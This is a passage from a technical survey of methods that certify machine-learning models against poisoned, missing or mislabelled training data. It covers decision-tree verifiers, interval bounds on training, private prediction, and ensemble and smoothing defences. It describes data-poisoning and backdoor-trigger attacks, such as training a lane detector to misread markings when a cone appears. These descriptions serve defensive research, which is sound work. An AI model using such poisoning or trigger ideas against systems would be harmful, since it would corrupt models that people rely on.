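Several surviving splits can send the same input to different groups. Suppose Antidote has reached the nine points up to 10 with $n = 1$, the input is 4, and the surviving splits are $x \le 3$ and $x \le 4$. The first sends the input to the group with points 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the second to the group with points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The box domain merges the two results into one pair $\langle T, n \rangle$. The merged set contains all nine points again. We must remove four points from it to get either group, and one more point may be missing, so $n$ rises from 1 to 5.

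The disjunctive domain keeps the two groups separate, each with five points and $n = 1$. This is more precise, but every group can produce several more at the next split. With four surviving splits at each level, a tree of depth 4 produces 256 cases. Exact ties have the same effect as overlapping scores, because the learner may break them either way.

Numerical features add further cases, since tree learners usually place the threshold halfway between neighbouring values. In the toy data, the threshold between 4 and 7 is 5.5. If the point at 4 is missing, the neighbours are 3 and 7, so the threshold moves to 5 and an input of 5.2 changes sides. Antidote groups nearby thresholds into ranges and sends an input inside a range down both branches.

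### What Antidote could prove

Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on five datasets: Iris flowers (120 training points), two sets of breast tumour data (664 and 456), and two versions of the handwritten ones and sevens (13,007 images), one in greyscale and one in black and white. For the digits, they tried to certify 100 test images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Digits | Depth | $n$ | Domain | Images certified | Average time | Memory |
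|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white | 3 | 64 | box | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Black-and-white | 3 | 64 | disjunctive | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |
| Grey | 2 | 64 | better of the two | 38 | about 800 s | not given |

Here $n = 64$ is about 0.5% of the training images. The largest value the paper highlights is $n = 192$, or 1.5%, for which Antidote proved robustness on one image of a seven in about a minute.

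Running time depends strongly on depth. For the black-and-white digits with $n = 64$, the disjunctive domain took an average of 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. At depth 4 and $n = 128$, every disjunctive run timed out, but the box domain still certified one image, so it is worth running both. Grey pixels were much harder than black-and-white ones. With grey pixels at depth 3, every disjunctive run timed out even with 0.05% of the images in doubt.

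A deeper tree isn't always less stable. On Iris, Antidote could prove very little at depth 1, because one group contained two species in equal numbers and a single removal could decide the majority. At depth 2, the tree splits that group again, which removes the problem.

### Stating how the data may be biased

Removing records accounts for planted points, but a dataset can also lack records it should contain or have wrong labels. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended Antidote to all three problems. Users can combine them and restrict each to a group, for example "up to 1% of the women wrongly received a negative evaluation".

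Only the formula for the class shares changes much. For the same ten points, with seven positives and up to two changes, the ranges are:

| Permitted change | Range of the positive share |
|---|---|
| Two recorded points are fake | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Two points are missing from the record | 0.583 to 0.75 |
| Two labels are wrong | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Two negative labels are wrong | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Missing points could have any features, so there may be infinitely many possible datasets. But the share depends only on their labels, so the formula just adds two positives or two negatives. Wrong labels change the share most, because each flip moves a point from one class to the other. If only the negative labels are in doubt, positives remain the majority.

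The soundness proof assumes a fixed list of possible splits. A learner that takes its thresholds from the data could use a missing point to create a threshold that isn't on the list. The user should fix the thresholds in advance so that the proof applies.

Meyer and colleagues tested the method on a survey of drug use (1,262 training records), the COMPAS data for predicting whether defendants will reoffend (4,629), and the Adult Income data for predicting who earns a high income (32,561). The table gives the percentage of test predictions they certified.

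| Dataset | Missing: 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | Wrong labels: 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, depth 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS, depth 1 | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income, depth 2 | 86.9 | 60.9 | out of memory | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory |

The rates depend heavily on how well the best split separates the classes. Separation is worst in COMPAS, where changing a few records can more easily change which class is in the majority.

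Certifying one Adult Income prediction took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB of memory when 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, but 5,200 seconds and 60 GB at 0.6%. Certification rates also fell as the trees got deeper. On COMPAS, when 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, the share of predictions certified fell from 71.5% at depth 1 to 34.0% at depth 3. If a split halves the data, all the errors could be in one half, where they would make up 0.2% of the points.

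To find out how many uncertified predictions are unstable, Meyer and colleagues took 100 COMPAS test cases and retrained on 10,000 random sets of flipped labels. With 0.5% of the labels flipped, retraining changed the prediction for 4 cases. The method had certified 9.3% of predictions at that level, so roughly 87% were neither certified nor shown to be unstable.

A more targeted search could narrow this gap. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) describes one for k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by the labels of the closest training points. An over-approximate analysis either proves that the prediction cannot change or narrows the search space. Systematic testing then searches that space for a dataset that changes the prediction.

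With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, the certified share also differed between groups, at 50.4% for White women and 0% for Black people. Random search also found more changed predictions for Black people, so over-approximation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Much of the gap disappeared when Meyer and colleagues assumed that the only errors were missed offences in White people's records. The result therefore depends on a judgement about where the bias lies, which can't be checked with the certificate.

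### Least squares: wrong labels without over-approximation

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, study linear regression when up to $k$ labels may be wrong, each within a given range. They skip gradient descent and use the formula for the least-squares weights:

$$\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ contains the labels. For a test input $x$, the prediction is

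$$\theta^\top x = z\,y, \qquad z = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top$$

If the inputs are exact, $z$ is a fixed list of weights, one for each training label. The prediction is the weighted sum of the labels, so the effect of changing one label doesn't depend on the others. To find the highest possible prediction, the method computes how much each label could raise it and adds the $k$ largest increases to the original prediction. It finds the lowest in the same way, using the $k$ largest decreases.

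For the three points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$ used earlier, $X^\top X$ is 6. A test input of 3 gives $z = (0.5, 1, 0.5)$ and a prediction of 3.5. If one label may be off by 0.5, the prediction can move by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on which label is wrong, so it lies between 3 and 4. If two labels may be wrong, it lies between 2.75 and 4.25. Both ranges are exact because some possible dataset gives the prediction at each end. Here $k$ applies to the whole dataset rather than to each batch.

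A least-squares model can also classify, with labels of $-1$ and 1 and a cut-off at 0. A prediction is robust if its exact range stays on one side of the cut-off. Meyer and colleagues report these percentages of robust predictions:

| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgage approval | Income above \$50,000 | Ones and sevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| 1% | 61.3 | 50.7 | 84.4 |
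| 2% | 33.7 | 23.3 | 60.8 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 13.1 |

Because the method is exact, a prediction fails the test only if some set of allowed label changes would reverse it. With 1% of the income labels in doubt, this is true of 49.3% of the test predictions. This is a worst case, since the harmful 1% can be different for each person and random mistakes would rarely hit exactly those labels.

Label errors do more harm when they are concentrated in a few labels. In a version that predicts the income itself, Meyer and colleagues counted a prediction as robust if it could move by at most \$2,000. Predictions were robust for 97.1% of people when 10% of the labels could be off by \$1,000, for 84.1% when 5% could be off by \$2,000, and for 69.6% when 1% could be off by \$10,000. The total error is the same in all three cases, but when fewer labels are wrong, all of the error can fall on the labels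 with the most weight.

In practice, they use ridge regression, where a larger penalty makes more predictions robust but reduces accuracy. They print the formula with a minus sign, as $X^\top X - \lambda I$, but ridge regression adds the penalty.

### When a box over the weights is enough

The exact method needs a new list $z$ for each test input. To handle many inputs, Meyer and colleagues instead apply the same procedure to each weight and store its lowest and highest possible values. These ranges form the smallest box that contains all the possible models, but predictions computed from the box can still be loose because, as in AGT's averaging rules, the bounds for different weights can rely on different wrong labels.

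In tests with a penalty that kept accuracy within 2% of the best, the box proved 90% of the digit predictions and over 60% of the income predictions robust when 1% of the labels could be wrong. When 2% of the labels could be wrong, it proved none robust on either dataset, although the exact method found that about 80% were. Checking 10,000 people in the income data took 31 seconds with the box and 384 seconds with the exact method. For 100 people, the exact method was faster, taking 2.5 seconds compared with 4.4 for the box.

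### Few steps, but sudden changes

The regression formula avoids the accumulated error that made the interval bounds for the three-point example 28 times too wide after ten steps. This advantage requires exact inputs, because uncertain inputs would make $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ uncertain too.

Tree learning also takes few steps, but its choices are discrete. A small change to a label moves regression weights only a little, but it can change which of two splits with nearly equal scores a tree learner picks, and the new split can change every group below it. Growing uncertainty therefore mainly adds cases to follow in the disjunctive domain and increases $n$ in the box domain.

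Neither learner depends on random starting weights or the order of the examples, so the guarantees still hold if someone shuffles the data and retrains. This isn't true of AGT's usual bounds. For trees, the guarantees also hold under a different tie-breaking rule, because the abstract learner keeps every tied split.

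## From parameter bounds to guarantees about predictions

Users rarely care about the weights themselves. They want to know whether different training data could have changed a diagnosis, a steering angle or an error rate. To find out, let $\Theta$ be the region inside the parameter bounds, and let $J(\theta)$ be any quantity that should stay small, such as the loss on a test point. Then

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J(A(D')) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

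To prove this, take any possible dataset $D'$. The bounds are sound, so $A(D')$ lies in $\Theta$, and $J(A(D'))$ therefore can't exceed the maximum of $J$ over $\Theta$.

The right-hand side now involves only a network whose weights lie in known intervals, not the datasets. The forward pass of interval training already handles such a network. IBP or CROWN gives an upper bound on the maximum, which is enough for a guarantee.

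### Correct and stable predictions

Sosnin and colleagues define two guarantees for a single test input. A prediction is certified correct if every model in $\Theta$ predicts the true label. It is certified stable if every model in $\Theta$ predicts the same label as the nominal model, even if that label is wrong. Users of a deployed classifier can check only stability, because its inputs arrive without labels.

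The test takes one forward pass with the parameter intervals, which gives an interval for each class's raw output. The prediction is stable if the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bounds for all the others. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives these outputs for one input:

| Class | Nominal output | Bounds for $n = 5$ | Bounds for $n = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | [2.1, 3.4] | [1.5, 4.0] |
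| B | 1.2 | [0.5, 1.8] | [−0.1, 2.4] |
| C | 0.1 | [−0.6, 0.9] | [−1.2, 1.4] |

For $n = 5$, the lower bound for A is 2.1, which is above the other classes' upper bounds of 1.8 and 0.9, so the prediction is certified stable. If the true label is A, it is also certified correct. If the true label is B, the model is wrong and would still be wrong if trained on any other possible dataset. For $n = 20$, the intervals for A and B overlap and the test fails, although the bounds still rule out C.

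A failed test doesn't show whether the prediction is stable, because the bounds may be too loose. For example, the lowest output for A and the highest for B may come from different models. Proving that a prediction is unstable requires finding a possible dataset that changes it. Failure is conclusive only when the nominal model's prediction is wrong. No method can certify that prediction as correct, because the nominal dataset is one of the possible datasets.

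### Bounding the difference between two outputs

Comparing separate intervals wastes precision when two outputs depend on the same uncertain neurons. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, whose output $h$ lies in $[1, 3]$. The weight from this neuron to class A lies in $[1.9, 2.1]$ and the weight to class B in $[0.9, 1.1]$. The separate outputs are

$$z_A \in [1.9, 6.3], \qquad z_B \in [0.9, 3.3]$$

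These intervals overlap, so the test fails. But both outputs use the same $h$, so their difference is

$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\,h \in [0.8, 1.2] \times [1, 3] = [0.8, 3.6]$$

This is always positive, so every model scores A above B. In a larger network, the method subtracts one row of the last weight matrix from another before multiplying by the hidden layer. With $K$ classes, it must compare the predicted class with each of the other $K - 1$.

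All of the gain comes from uncertainty in the hidden layer. If the inputs are exact and training changed only the last layer, $h$ is a single number and both tests give the same answer.

### Guarantees for a whole test set

Sosnin and colleagues bound a model's average loss over a test set to limit the damage from attacks that try to make the model useless. For attacks with a more specific aim, they bound the share of predictions that fall outside a safe set. For a steering network, the safe set could contain all angles within two degrees of the correct one. If the safe set contains only the true label, the certified accuracy is one minus the bound on that share.

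The simplest way to compute these bounds is to take the worst case for each test point and average the results. As with certified accuracy, this can be pessimistic because each point may have a different worst model. Suppose a model predicts the same value $\theta$ for two test points with targets 0 and 1, and $\theta$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The squared error on each point can reach 1, so the bound on the average is 1, but no single model has an average error above 0.5. Optimising over both points jointly would give 0.5 but requires more computation.

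### When the test input can change too

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as a faint pattern. The trained model behaves normally unless a test input contains the trigger. A guarantee that accounts only for changes to the training data doesn't cover this attack, because it applies only to the unmodified test input.

Lorenz and colleagues designed FullCert to cover changes to the training data and the test input together. Its condition for a test input $x$ with label $y$ is

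$$f(x', \theta) = y \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon'$$

The forward pass starts from an interval for the input instead of an exact value. If a model has one weight in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and the input is 2, the output lies in $[1.8, 2.2]$. If the input may also change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output lies in $[1.71, 2.31]$.

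The joint guarantee is harder to obtain because both sources of uncertainty widen the output bounds. For the retinal scans described earlier, test-time changes of 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%, even with clean training data.

A small limit on the change to each pixel also excludes visible triggers. Sosnin and colleagues mention a lane-detection system that an attacker can train to misread road markings when a traffic cone is in view. To cover this attack, the set of test inputs would have to allow any value for every pixel the cone might occupy, and the perturbation model for training would have to allow equally large changes.

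### Deletion requests

A company that expects up to $n$ deletion requests can compute bounds for the removal of $n$ points when it first trains a model. If the bounds prove that a prediction is stable, retraining without the deleted records would give the same prediction, provided the data order, starting values and settings stay fixed. Sosnin and colleagues suggest the company could then keep the model online and retrain later. Many other certified deletion methods bound how far an updated model is from a retrained one, which doesn't directly show whether a particular prediction would change.

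The certificates could also help systems that split their data among several models and retrain only the models affected by a request. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, point out that attackers could take such a system offline by sending many requests at once. If requests land at random on ten models, hitting every model takes about 29 requests on average. If each model can absorb ten requests before going offline, an attacker needs at least 110. In the meantime, the system can answer only queries whose predictions are certified stable.

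The guarantee covers only the predicted label. The stored weights still depend on the deleted records, and the probability reported with the label may too. If the system declines to answer uncertified queries, its refusals can also reveal information about those records, because the company used them to compute the certificates. The guarantee does not establish whether unchanged labels satisfy a legal right to deletion.

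### Private prediction

Differential privacy limits what an output can reveal about one person's record. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, replacing one record can make an output at most 7.4 times as likely. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the radius of a perturbation.)

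Deterministic parameter bounds alone do not make a released model private. They limit how much one record can change the weights, but they add no randomness, so the exact weights may still reveal whether that record was in the data.

The bounds can help with private prediction, where a company keeps its model secret and adds noise to the model's answers. If a classifier's output $f(x)$ is 0 or 1, the company releases 1 when $f(x)$ plus noise is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The required noise depends on the sensitivity, which is how much replacing one training record can change $f(x)$. The global sensitivity is the largest such change across all datasets, which is 1 here. A standard method therefore adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to every answer.

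For most inputs, no single record can change the prediction. Releasing only those predictions without noise can still reveal information about the dataset, because whether a single record can change a prediction also depends on the data. Suppose dataset $D$ gives a 1 that no single record can change, so it is released without noise. A neighbouring dataset also gives a 1, but a single record could change it, so it is released with noise that can turn it into a 0. Anyone who sees a 0 then knows that the dataset was not $D$.

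Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith solved this problem in 2007 with the smooth sensitivity, which also takes nearby datasets into account. Let $A_k$ be the largest sensitivity at any dataset within $k$ replacements of the recorded one. The smooth sensitivity is

$$SS = \max_{k \ge 0}\; e^{-\beta k} A_k$$

Suppose that AGT certifies a prediction as stable under up to $n'$ replacements. Take a dataset that is $k$ replacements away, with $k < n'$. Its neighbours are at most $k + 1 \le n'$ replacements away, so they all give the same label, and $A_k = 0$. For $k \ge n'$, we know only that $A_k \le 1$. The largest remaining term is the one for $k = n'$, so

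$$SS \le e^{-\beta n'}$$

Adding Cauchy noise with scale $6\,SS/\varepsilon$ satisfies differential privacy if $\beta \le \varepsilon/6$. For $\varepsilon = 2$, we can use $\beta = 1/3$. A prediction that is stable under ten replacements then has a smooth sensitivity of at most $e^{-10/3} \approx 0.036$, compared with a global sensitivity of 1. The next table shows how often the noise changes the released label.

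| Noise | Certified $n'$ | Scale | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | not used | 0.5 | 18% |
| Cauchy | 0 | 3 | 45% |
| Cauchy | 7 | 0.29 | 17% |
| Cauchy | 10 | 0.11 | 7% |
| Cauchy | 20 | 0.004 | 0.2% |

Cauchy noise is better only for predictions that are stable under at least seven replacements, and much worse for those without a certificate. The company can't choose between the two kinds of noise based on $n'$, because the choice would reveal information about the data.

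### Experiments with private prediction

Wicker and colleagues tested this approach on three tasks. On 3,000 points from two clusters, the sensitivity bound was close to 1 near the decision boundary and fell exponentially with distance from it.

The second task was the fine-tuning on retinal scans described earlier, with the 7,754 images of the rare disease treated as private and the rest as public. When only a few records could change, the method certified well over 90% of the test predictions as stable. Accuracy on the disease ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending mainly on the clipping limit. A lower limit reduced accuracy but allowed more predictions to be certified.

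The third task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative with a small network on top of the language model GPT-2. Accuracy reached almost 80%, and some predictions were stable under up to 50 changes to the 40,000 reviews. The guarantees weakened as training continued.

On the scans, accuracy stayed high at values of $\varepsilon$ up to ten times smaller when the noise was based on the certificates rather than on the global sensitivity. The experiments don't include a comparison with private training, which adds noise while the model learns and has usually been more accurate than private prediction at the same level of privacy.

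The tenfold gain may also be overstated. The 2024 paper uses $e^{-2\beta k}$ instead of $e^{-\beta k}$, where $k$ is the smallest number of changes for which there is no certificate. If one record can change a prediction, the prediction's smooth sensitivity is 1, but the 2024 formula gives 0.51 for $\beta = 1/3$, which leads to too little noise. The later formula by Sosnin and colleagues, derived above, avoids this problem.

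Another problem arises if the company runs AGT for only a few values of $n$ to save time, as Wicker and colleagues recommend. The privacy proof requires an upper bound on the smooth sensitivity that changes by at most a factor of $e^{\beta}$ when one record changes, though Sosnin and colleagues state that any upper bound can be used to set the noise. If the company tests only $n = 10$ and $n = 50$, replacing one record could reduce the largest certified $n$ from 50 to 10. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the chance of releasing the other label would then rise about 600,000-fold, although the definition allows a factor of only 7.4.

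With plain interval bounds, the company can avoid such jumps by testing every $n$ from 1 to a fixed maximum. The bounds for a neighbouring dataset with $n - 1$ replacements always lie inside the bounds for the recorded dataset with $n$ replacements, so the certified number can't fall by more than 1.

Even with the right noise, the guarantee covers each answer separately. Under the basic rule for combining answers, the $\varepsilon$ values add, so 100 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10. The weights, the parameter bounds and the certified values of $n'$ must stay secret.

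*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* extends the approach to regression, where one record might change a prediction by any amount, so the global sensitivity can be infinite. It also introduces a training algorithm that uses the bounds to decide how much noise to add to the parameters to make the released model private. In tests on digits and film reviews, the algorithm produced more accurate models at small $\varepsilon$ than DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, with the same settings.

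### Performance on fresh data

The generalisation gap is the amount by which a model's average loss on fresh data exceeds its loss on the training data. A training algorithm is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the model's loss on any test point. The gap is then small on average, because the model can't have fitted any single training example much better than a fresh one. Classical proofs of stability rely on assumptions that neural networks often violate, such as a convex loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (October 2026) instead compute stability from parameter bounds.

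For each test point, they pass the bounds for $k$ replacements through the network and obtain an interval for the loss. Let $w_k$ be the average width of these intervals over fresh data. The widths are capped at $M$, the range of the loss when all $N$ training examples may be replaced. As in private prediction, the method gives less weight to datasets that are further away:

$$B = \max_{0 \le k \le N}\; e^{-\beta k}\, w_{k+1}$$

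They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training data,

$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; B \cdot \exp\!\left(\beta \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{2} \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tfrac{N\beta^2}{8}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any $N$. Estimating the average widths requires a separate validation set, which adds an error term and a further small chance of failure.

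The bound is useful only if $M$ is finite, which clipping helps to ensure. One experiment used 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping limit of 0.1, so no parameter could move more than 1 from its starting value.

The bound also requires certificates for many simultaneous replacements. If the widths are below $M$ only for up to $r$ replacements, the term for $k = r$ is $e^{-\beta r} M$. The bound's exponential factor cancels the reduction from $e^{-\beta r}$ unless $r$ is larger than $\sqrt{(N/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that threshold is about 122. If the certificates give widths below $M$ only up to that threshold, the bound is at least $M$ for every $\beta$.

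Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compared their bounds with the measured gap on half-moons data, handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and hate speech on Twitter. For the photographs and tweets, they trained only a classifier on top of an existing network. They report that their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds and comparable to numerical estimates that have no guarantee. On the half-moons data, one of those estimates was consistently below the measured gap, so it was not a valid bound. As in other uses of AGT, smaller clipping limits gave tighter bounds and deeper networks gave looser bounds.

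The theorem bounds the average gap over all possible training sets, not the gap of the one model actually trained. A second result covers that model but is much weaker. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it multiplies the largest possible change in the loss by about 246, so even a change of 0.01 gives a bound above 2. Both results assume that fresh data comes from the same distribution as the training data. A looser bound for a deeper network doesn't prove that the network generalises worse, since the extra width may come entirely from over-approximation.

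## Cost, scaling limits and comparison with other guarantees

Running time and the width of the bounds both limit interval training, but the bounds usually become too wide to be useful before training becomes too slow. In the three-point example, going from 10 to 20 steps doubles the running time but makes the interval 30 times as wide. Ensembles that vote on each prediction avoid this problem and give stronger guarantees against label flips, but they replace the original model and need far more training.

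### Running time

Sosnin and colleagues estimate that an interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons and a batch of $b$ examples, ordinary training and IBP both need on the order of $bmn^2$ operations per step. CROWN needs on the order of $bm^2n^3$, about $mn$ times as many, which is a factor of 100 for two layers of 50 neurons.

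Sosnin and colleagues measured these times per step on a server with two graphics processors:

| Task | Ordinary training | AGT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.12 s | 0.25 s | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 s | 0.96 s | 9.6 |
| Steering angles | 42 s | 53 s | 1.3 |

The typical running time is reported to be less than twice that of ordinary training. The digits and the steering angles are below that ratio, the electricity data are slightly above it, and the retinal scans are far above it. The low ratios are probably due to work that doesn't involve intervals. For the digits, the times include compressing each image to 32 numbers. In the steering network, the images and the frozen layers are exact, so most of the forward pass is ordinary arithmetic.

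Training on the retinal scans had no such advantage when their pixels could change, because the intervals then had to pass through the frozen layers too. For bounded changes, AGT also computes two sets of gradient bounds. Each set takes four times the computation of an ordinary training step, so with the ordinary step included, the total is nine times as much even without CROWN.

FullCert has a larger overhead. Lorenz and colleagues report 7.6 seconds for 100 passes over Two-Moons, compared with 0.5 seconds for the same network in PyTorch. On the handwritten ones and sevens, one pass took 2 seconds, compared with 0.38 in PyTorch. They explain that their library, BoundFlow, is less optimised than PyTorch.

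Network size probably also matters. With batches of 100, an ordinary step takes about half a millisecond on Two-Moons and 4 milliseconds on the digits. Much of the time in such short steps goes into launching operations on the graphics processor, and interval training launches many more of them. This would explain why the ratio falls from 15 on Two-Moons to 5 on the digits.

The total times are modest because the training runs are short. At the speeds in the table, the 205 steps on the electricity data take under a minute and the three steps on the digits about five seconds. Two passes over all 31,573 images would take about seven minutes for the steering network. The exact mixed-integer program for the half-moons classifier took nearly an hour for ten parameters.

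### Memory

AGT's averaging rules compare the gradient bounds of different examples, so a simple implementation stores them all. Take a network with 784 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and ten outputs, which has 39,760 parameters. For a batch of 60,000 images, the lower and upper bounds in single precision take up

$$60{,}000 \times 39{,}760 \times 2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 19 \text{ GB}$$

Bounded changes double this to 38 GB, because they need the second set of bounds. If the inputs are first compressed to 32 numbers, the same network has 2,160 parameters, and one set of bounds takes up about 1 GB.

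A program can avoid most of this storage. Under the removal rule, the sum of the $b - n$ largest upper bounds equals the sum of all the upper bounds minus the sum of the $n$ smallest. The program can therefore process the batch in small groups and keep only a running total and the $n$ smallest values for each parameter. With $n = 600$, storing these values for both ends of the intervals takes about 0.2 GB instead of 19 GB. The same method works for replacement and bounded changes. FullCert needs only the running totals, because every example may change.

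### Training from scratch

FullCert trains every layer under bounds. With random starting values, Lorenz and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons at a radius of 0.001, and 60% on the ones and sevens at a radius of 0.0001. Each guarantee covers simultaneous changes within that radius to all the training inputs and the test input. The 82.2% average given earlier for Two-Moons at the same radius comes from two-layer networks, while these tests used three layers by default.

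The 60% is a weak result, because a model that always answers "one" would be right for about half of the test images and completely stable under any change to the data. Ordinary training separates ones from sevens almost perfectly, but the bounds could not certify most of what the model had learned, even at a radius far smaller than one grey level.

Sosnin and colleagues also trained every layer under bounds on the electricity data, their largest dataset. It has about two million records, but the standard network has only 651 parameters.

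### Fine-tuning larger networks

Sosnin and colleagues started from a pretrained network and bounded only part of it when the images were larger than the digit images or the task was harder.

Their network classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a dense layer of 100 units. They pretrained it without the rarest disease, drusen, then trained only the final dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. Certified accuracy fell below the pretrained model's accuracy once about 500 scans could change by more than 0.02 per pixel. That radius is 200 times the one FullCert used for digits, but only a twelfth of the batch could change and only one layer was trained.

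Sosnin and colleagues describe the corresponding limit for label errors, about 600 scans, as 20% of the drusen scans in each batch. However, the technical appendix of the 2024 paper gives the share of new data in each batch as 30%, not 50%. At 30%, a batch would contain 1,800 drusen scans, and the limit would be about a third of them.

Relabelling random drusen scans as healthy and retraining the layer reduced accuracy significantly, but accuracy stayed within the certified bounds. So at least part of the bounds' width reflects real damage that wrong labels can do.

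Training had to clip the gradients when the attacker could change both features and labels without limit. Sosnin and colleagues write that a higher clipping limit improved certified accuracy and reduced ordinary accuracy, but they probably meant stronger clipping, which is a lower limit. Under the averaging rule, a higher limit gives each planted point more influence, which suggests the opposite effect, and Wicker and colleagues found that opposite effect on the same kind of scans.

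The steering network, PilotNet, predicts the steering angle from a camera image of 39,600 numbers. It has convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters and dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 units. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained it on five driving videos and fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth, which had difficult lighting. They assumed that only the steering angles recorded for the sixth video could be wrong. Fine-tuning reduced the error on that video, but the certified limit on the error rose with the number of labels that could be wrong, and much faster when each label could be further off.

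Both guarantees treat the frozen layers as exact. They would not cover an attack on the five videos or the scans used for pretraining.

### Language models

The tests on text used language models in the same way. For the film reviews, GPT-2 turned each review into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and AGT bounded the training of a small network that takes these embeddings as inputs. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but its weights never changed. The guarantee therefore covers wrong or missing reviews, but not manipulated text in GPT-2's training data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker likewise kept the underlying networks fixed in their tests on photographs and tweets.

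Training the transformer itself under bounds would be difficult. Its attention layers multiply two sets of values that both depend on uncertain weights, then apply a softmax, which interval methods already bound loosely. Its normalisation layers divide by the spread of the values. As with Adam, interval division fails if the divisor could be zero, and gives enormous bounds if the divisor could only come close to zero.

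Memory would be a problem too. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so the gradient bounds for a single example would need about 1 GB. But the bounds would probably become too wide to be useful before memory became the obstacle, because they would have to pass through a dozen layers of uncertain weights in every step.

### Partition ensembles

Other methods avoid parameter bounds. Levine and Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) in 2020. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so changing one example doesn't move the others.

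Suppose 3,000 models classify a digit, with 2,000 votes for "3" and 600 for the runner-up, "5". A wrong label affects only the model trained on the part that contains it, provided the division into parts ignores the labels. At worst, this model switches from "3" to "5", which reduces the lead by two votes. The lead is 1,400 votes, so a tie would take at least 700 wrong labels, and fewer would leave the prediction unchanged.

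The argument doesn't depend on how the models work, so the model for each part can use any architecture, optimiser and number of steps, as long as training on the same part always gives the same model. The limit on wrong labels applies to the whole dataset, whereas AGT's calculation uses a limit per batch. The method also covers planted and deleted examples. Replacing one example can affect two models, since the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

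But DPA gives no protection if every example can change slightly, as in FullCert's perturbation model, because then every model's vote could change. Each model also trains on little data, only 20 images when the 60,000 training digits are divided among 3,000 models.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the data. To protect against wrong labels, it predicts the class that the trained model would output most often if each training label were flipped at random with a fixed probability. Changing a few recorded labels hardly affects the distribution of the noisy datasets, so a class with a large enough lead must remain the most frequent.

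Smoothing methods usually estimate these frequencies from random samples, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by deriving a bound from a formula, but their method applies only to linear models and label flips.

BagFlip combines random subsets of the data with random flips of features and labels. It can guarantee that a prediction stays the same when an attacker changes a few entries in some of the training examples and in the test input. The guarantee therefore covers backdoor triggers that change only a few pixels. BagFlip works only for features with a limited number of possible values, such as black-and-white pixels.

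The problem is difficult even on a small dataset. Lorenz and colleagues report that an earlier smoothing method, which Wang and colleagues applied to 100 black-and-white digits in 2020, could guarantee predictions against changes to only two pixels across all the training images and the test image.

| Method | Changes to the training data | Can the test input change? | Models trained | Certainty |
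|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | any change to a limited number of examples | no | 3,000 in the MNIST test | deterministic |
| Smoothing by Rosenfeld and colleagues | a limited number of label flips | no | one linear model | deterministic |
| BagFlip | a few entries in a limited share of examples | yes, a few entries | 1,000 | high probability |
| FullCert | small changes to every input | yes, small changes | one | deterministic |
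| AGT | limited changes, removal or replacement | yes, small changes | one | deterministic |

Certified accuracies for different kinds of change, such as those of FullCert and BagFlip, can't be compared directly.

### The label-flip test on MNIST

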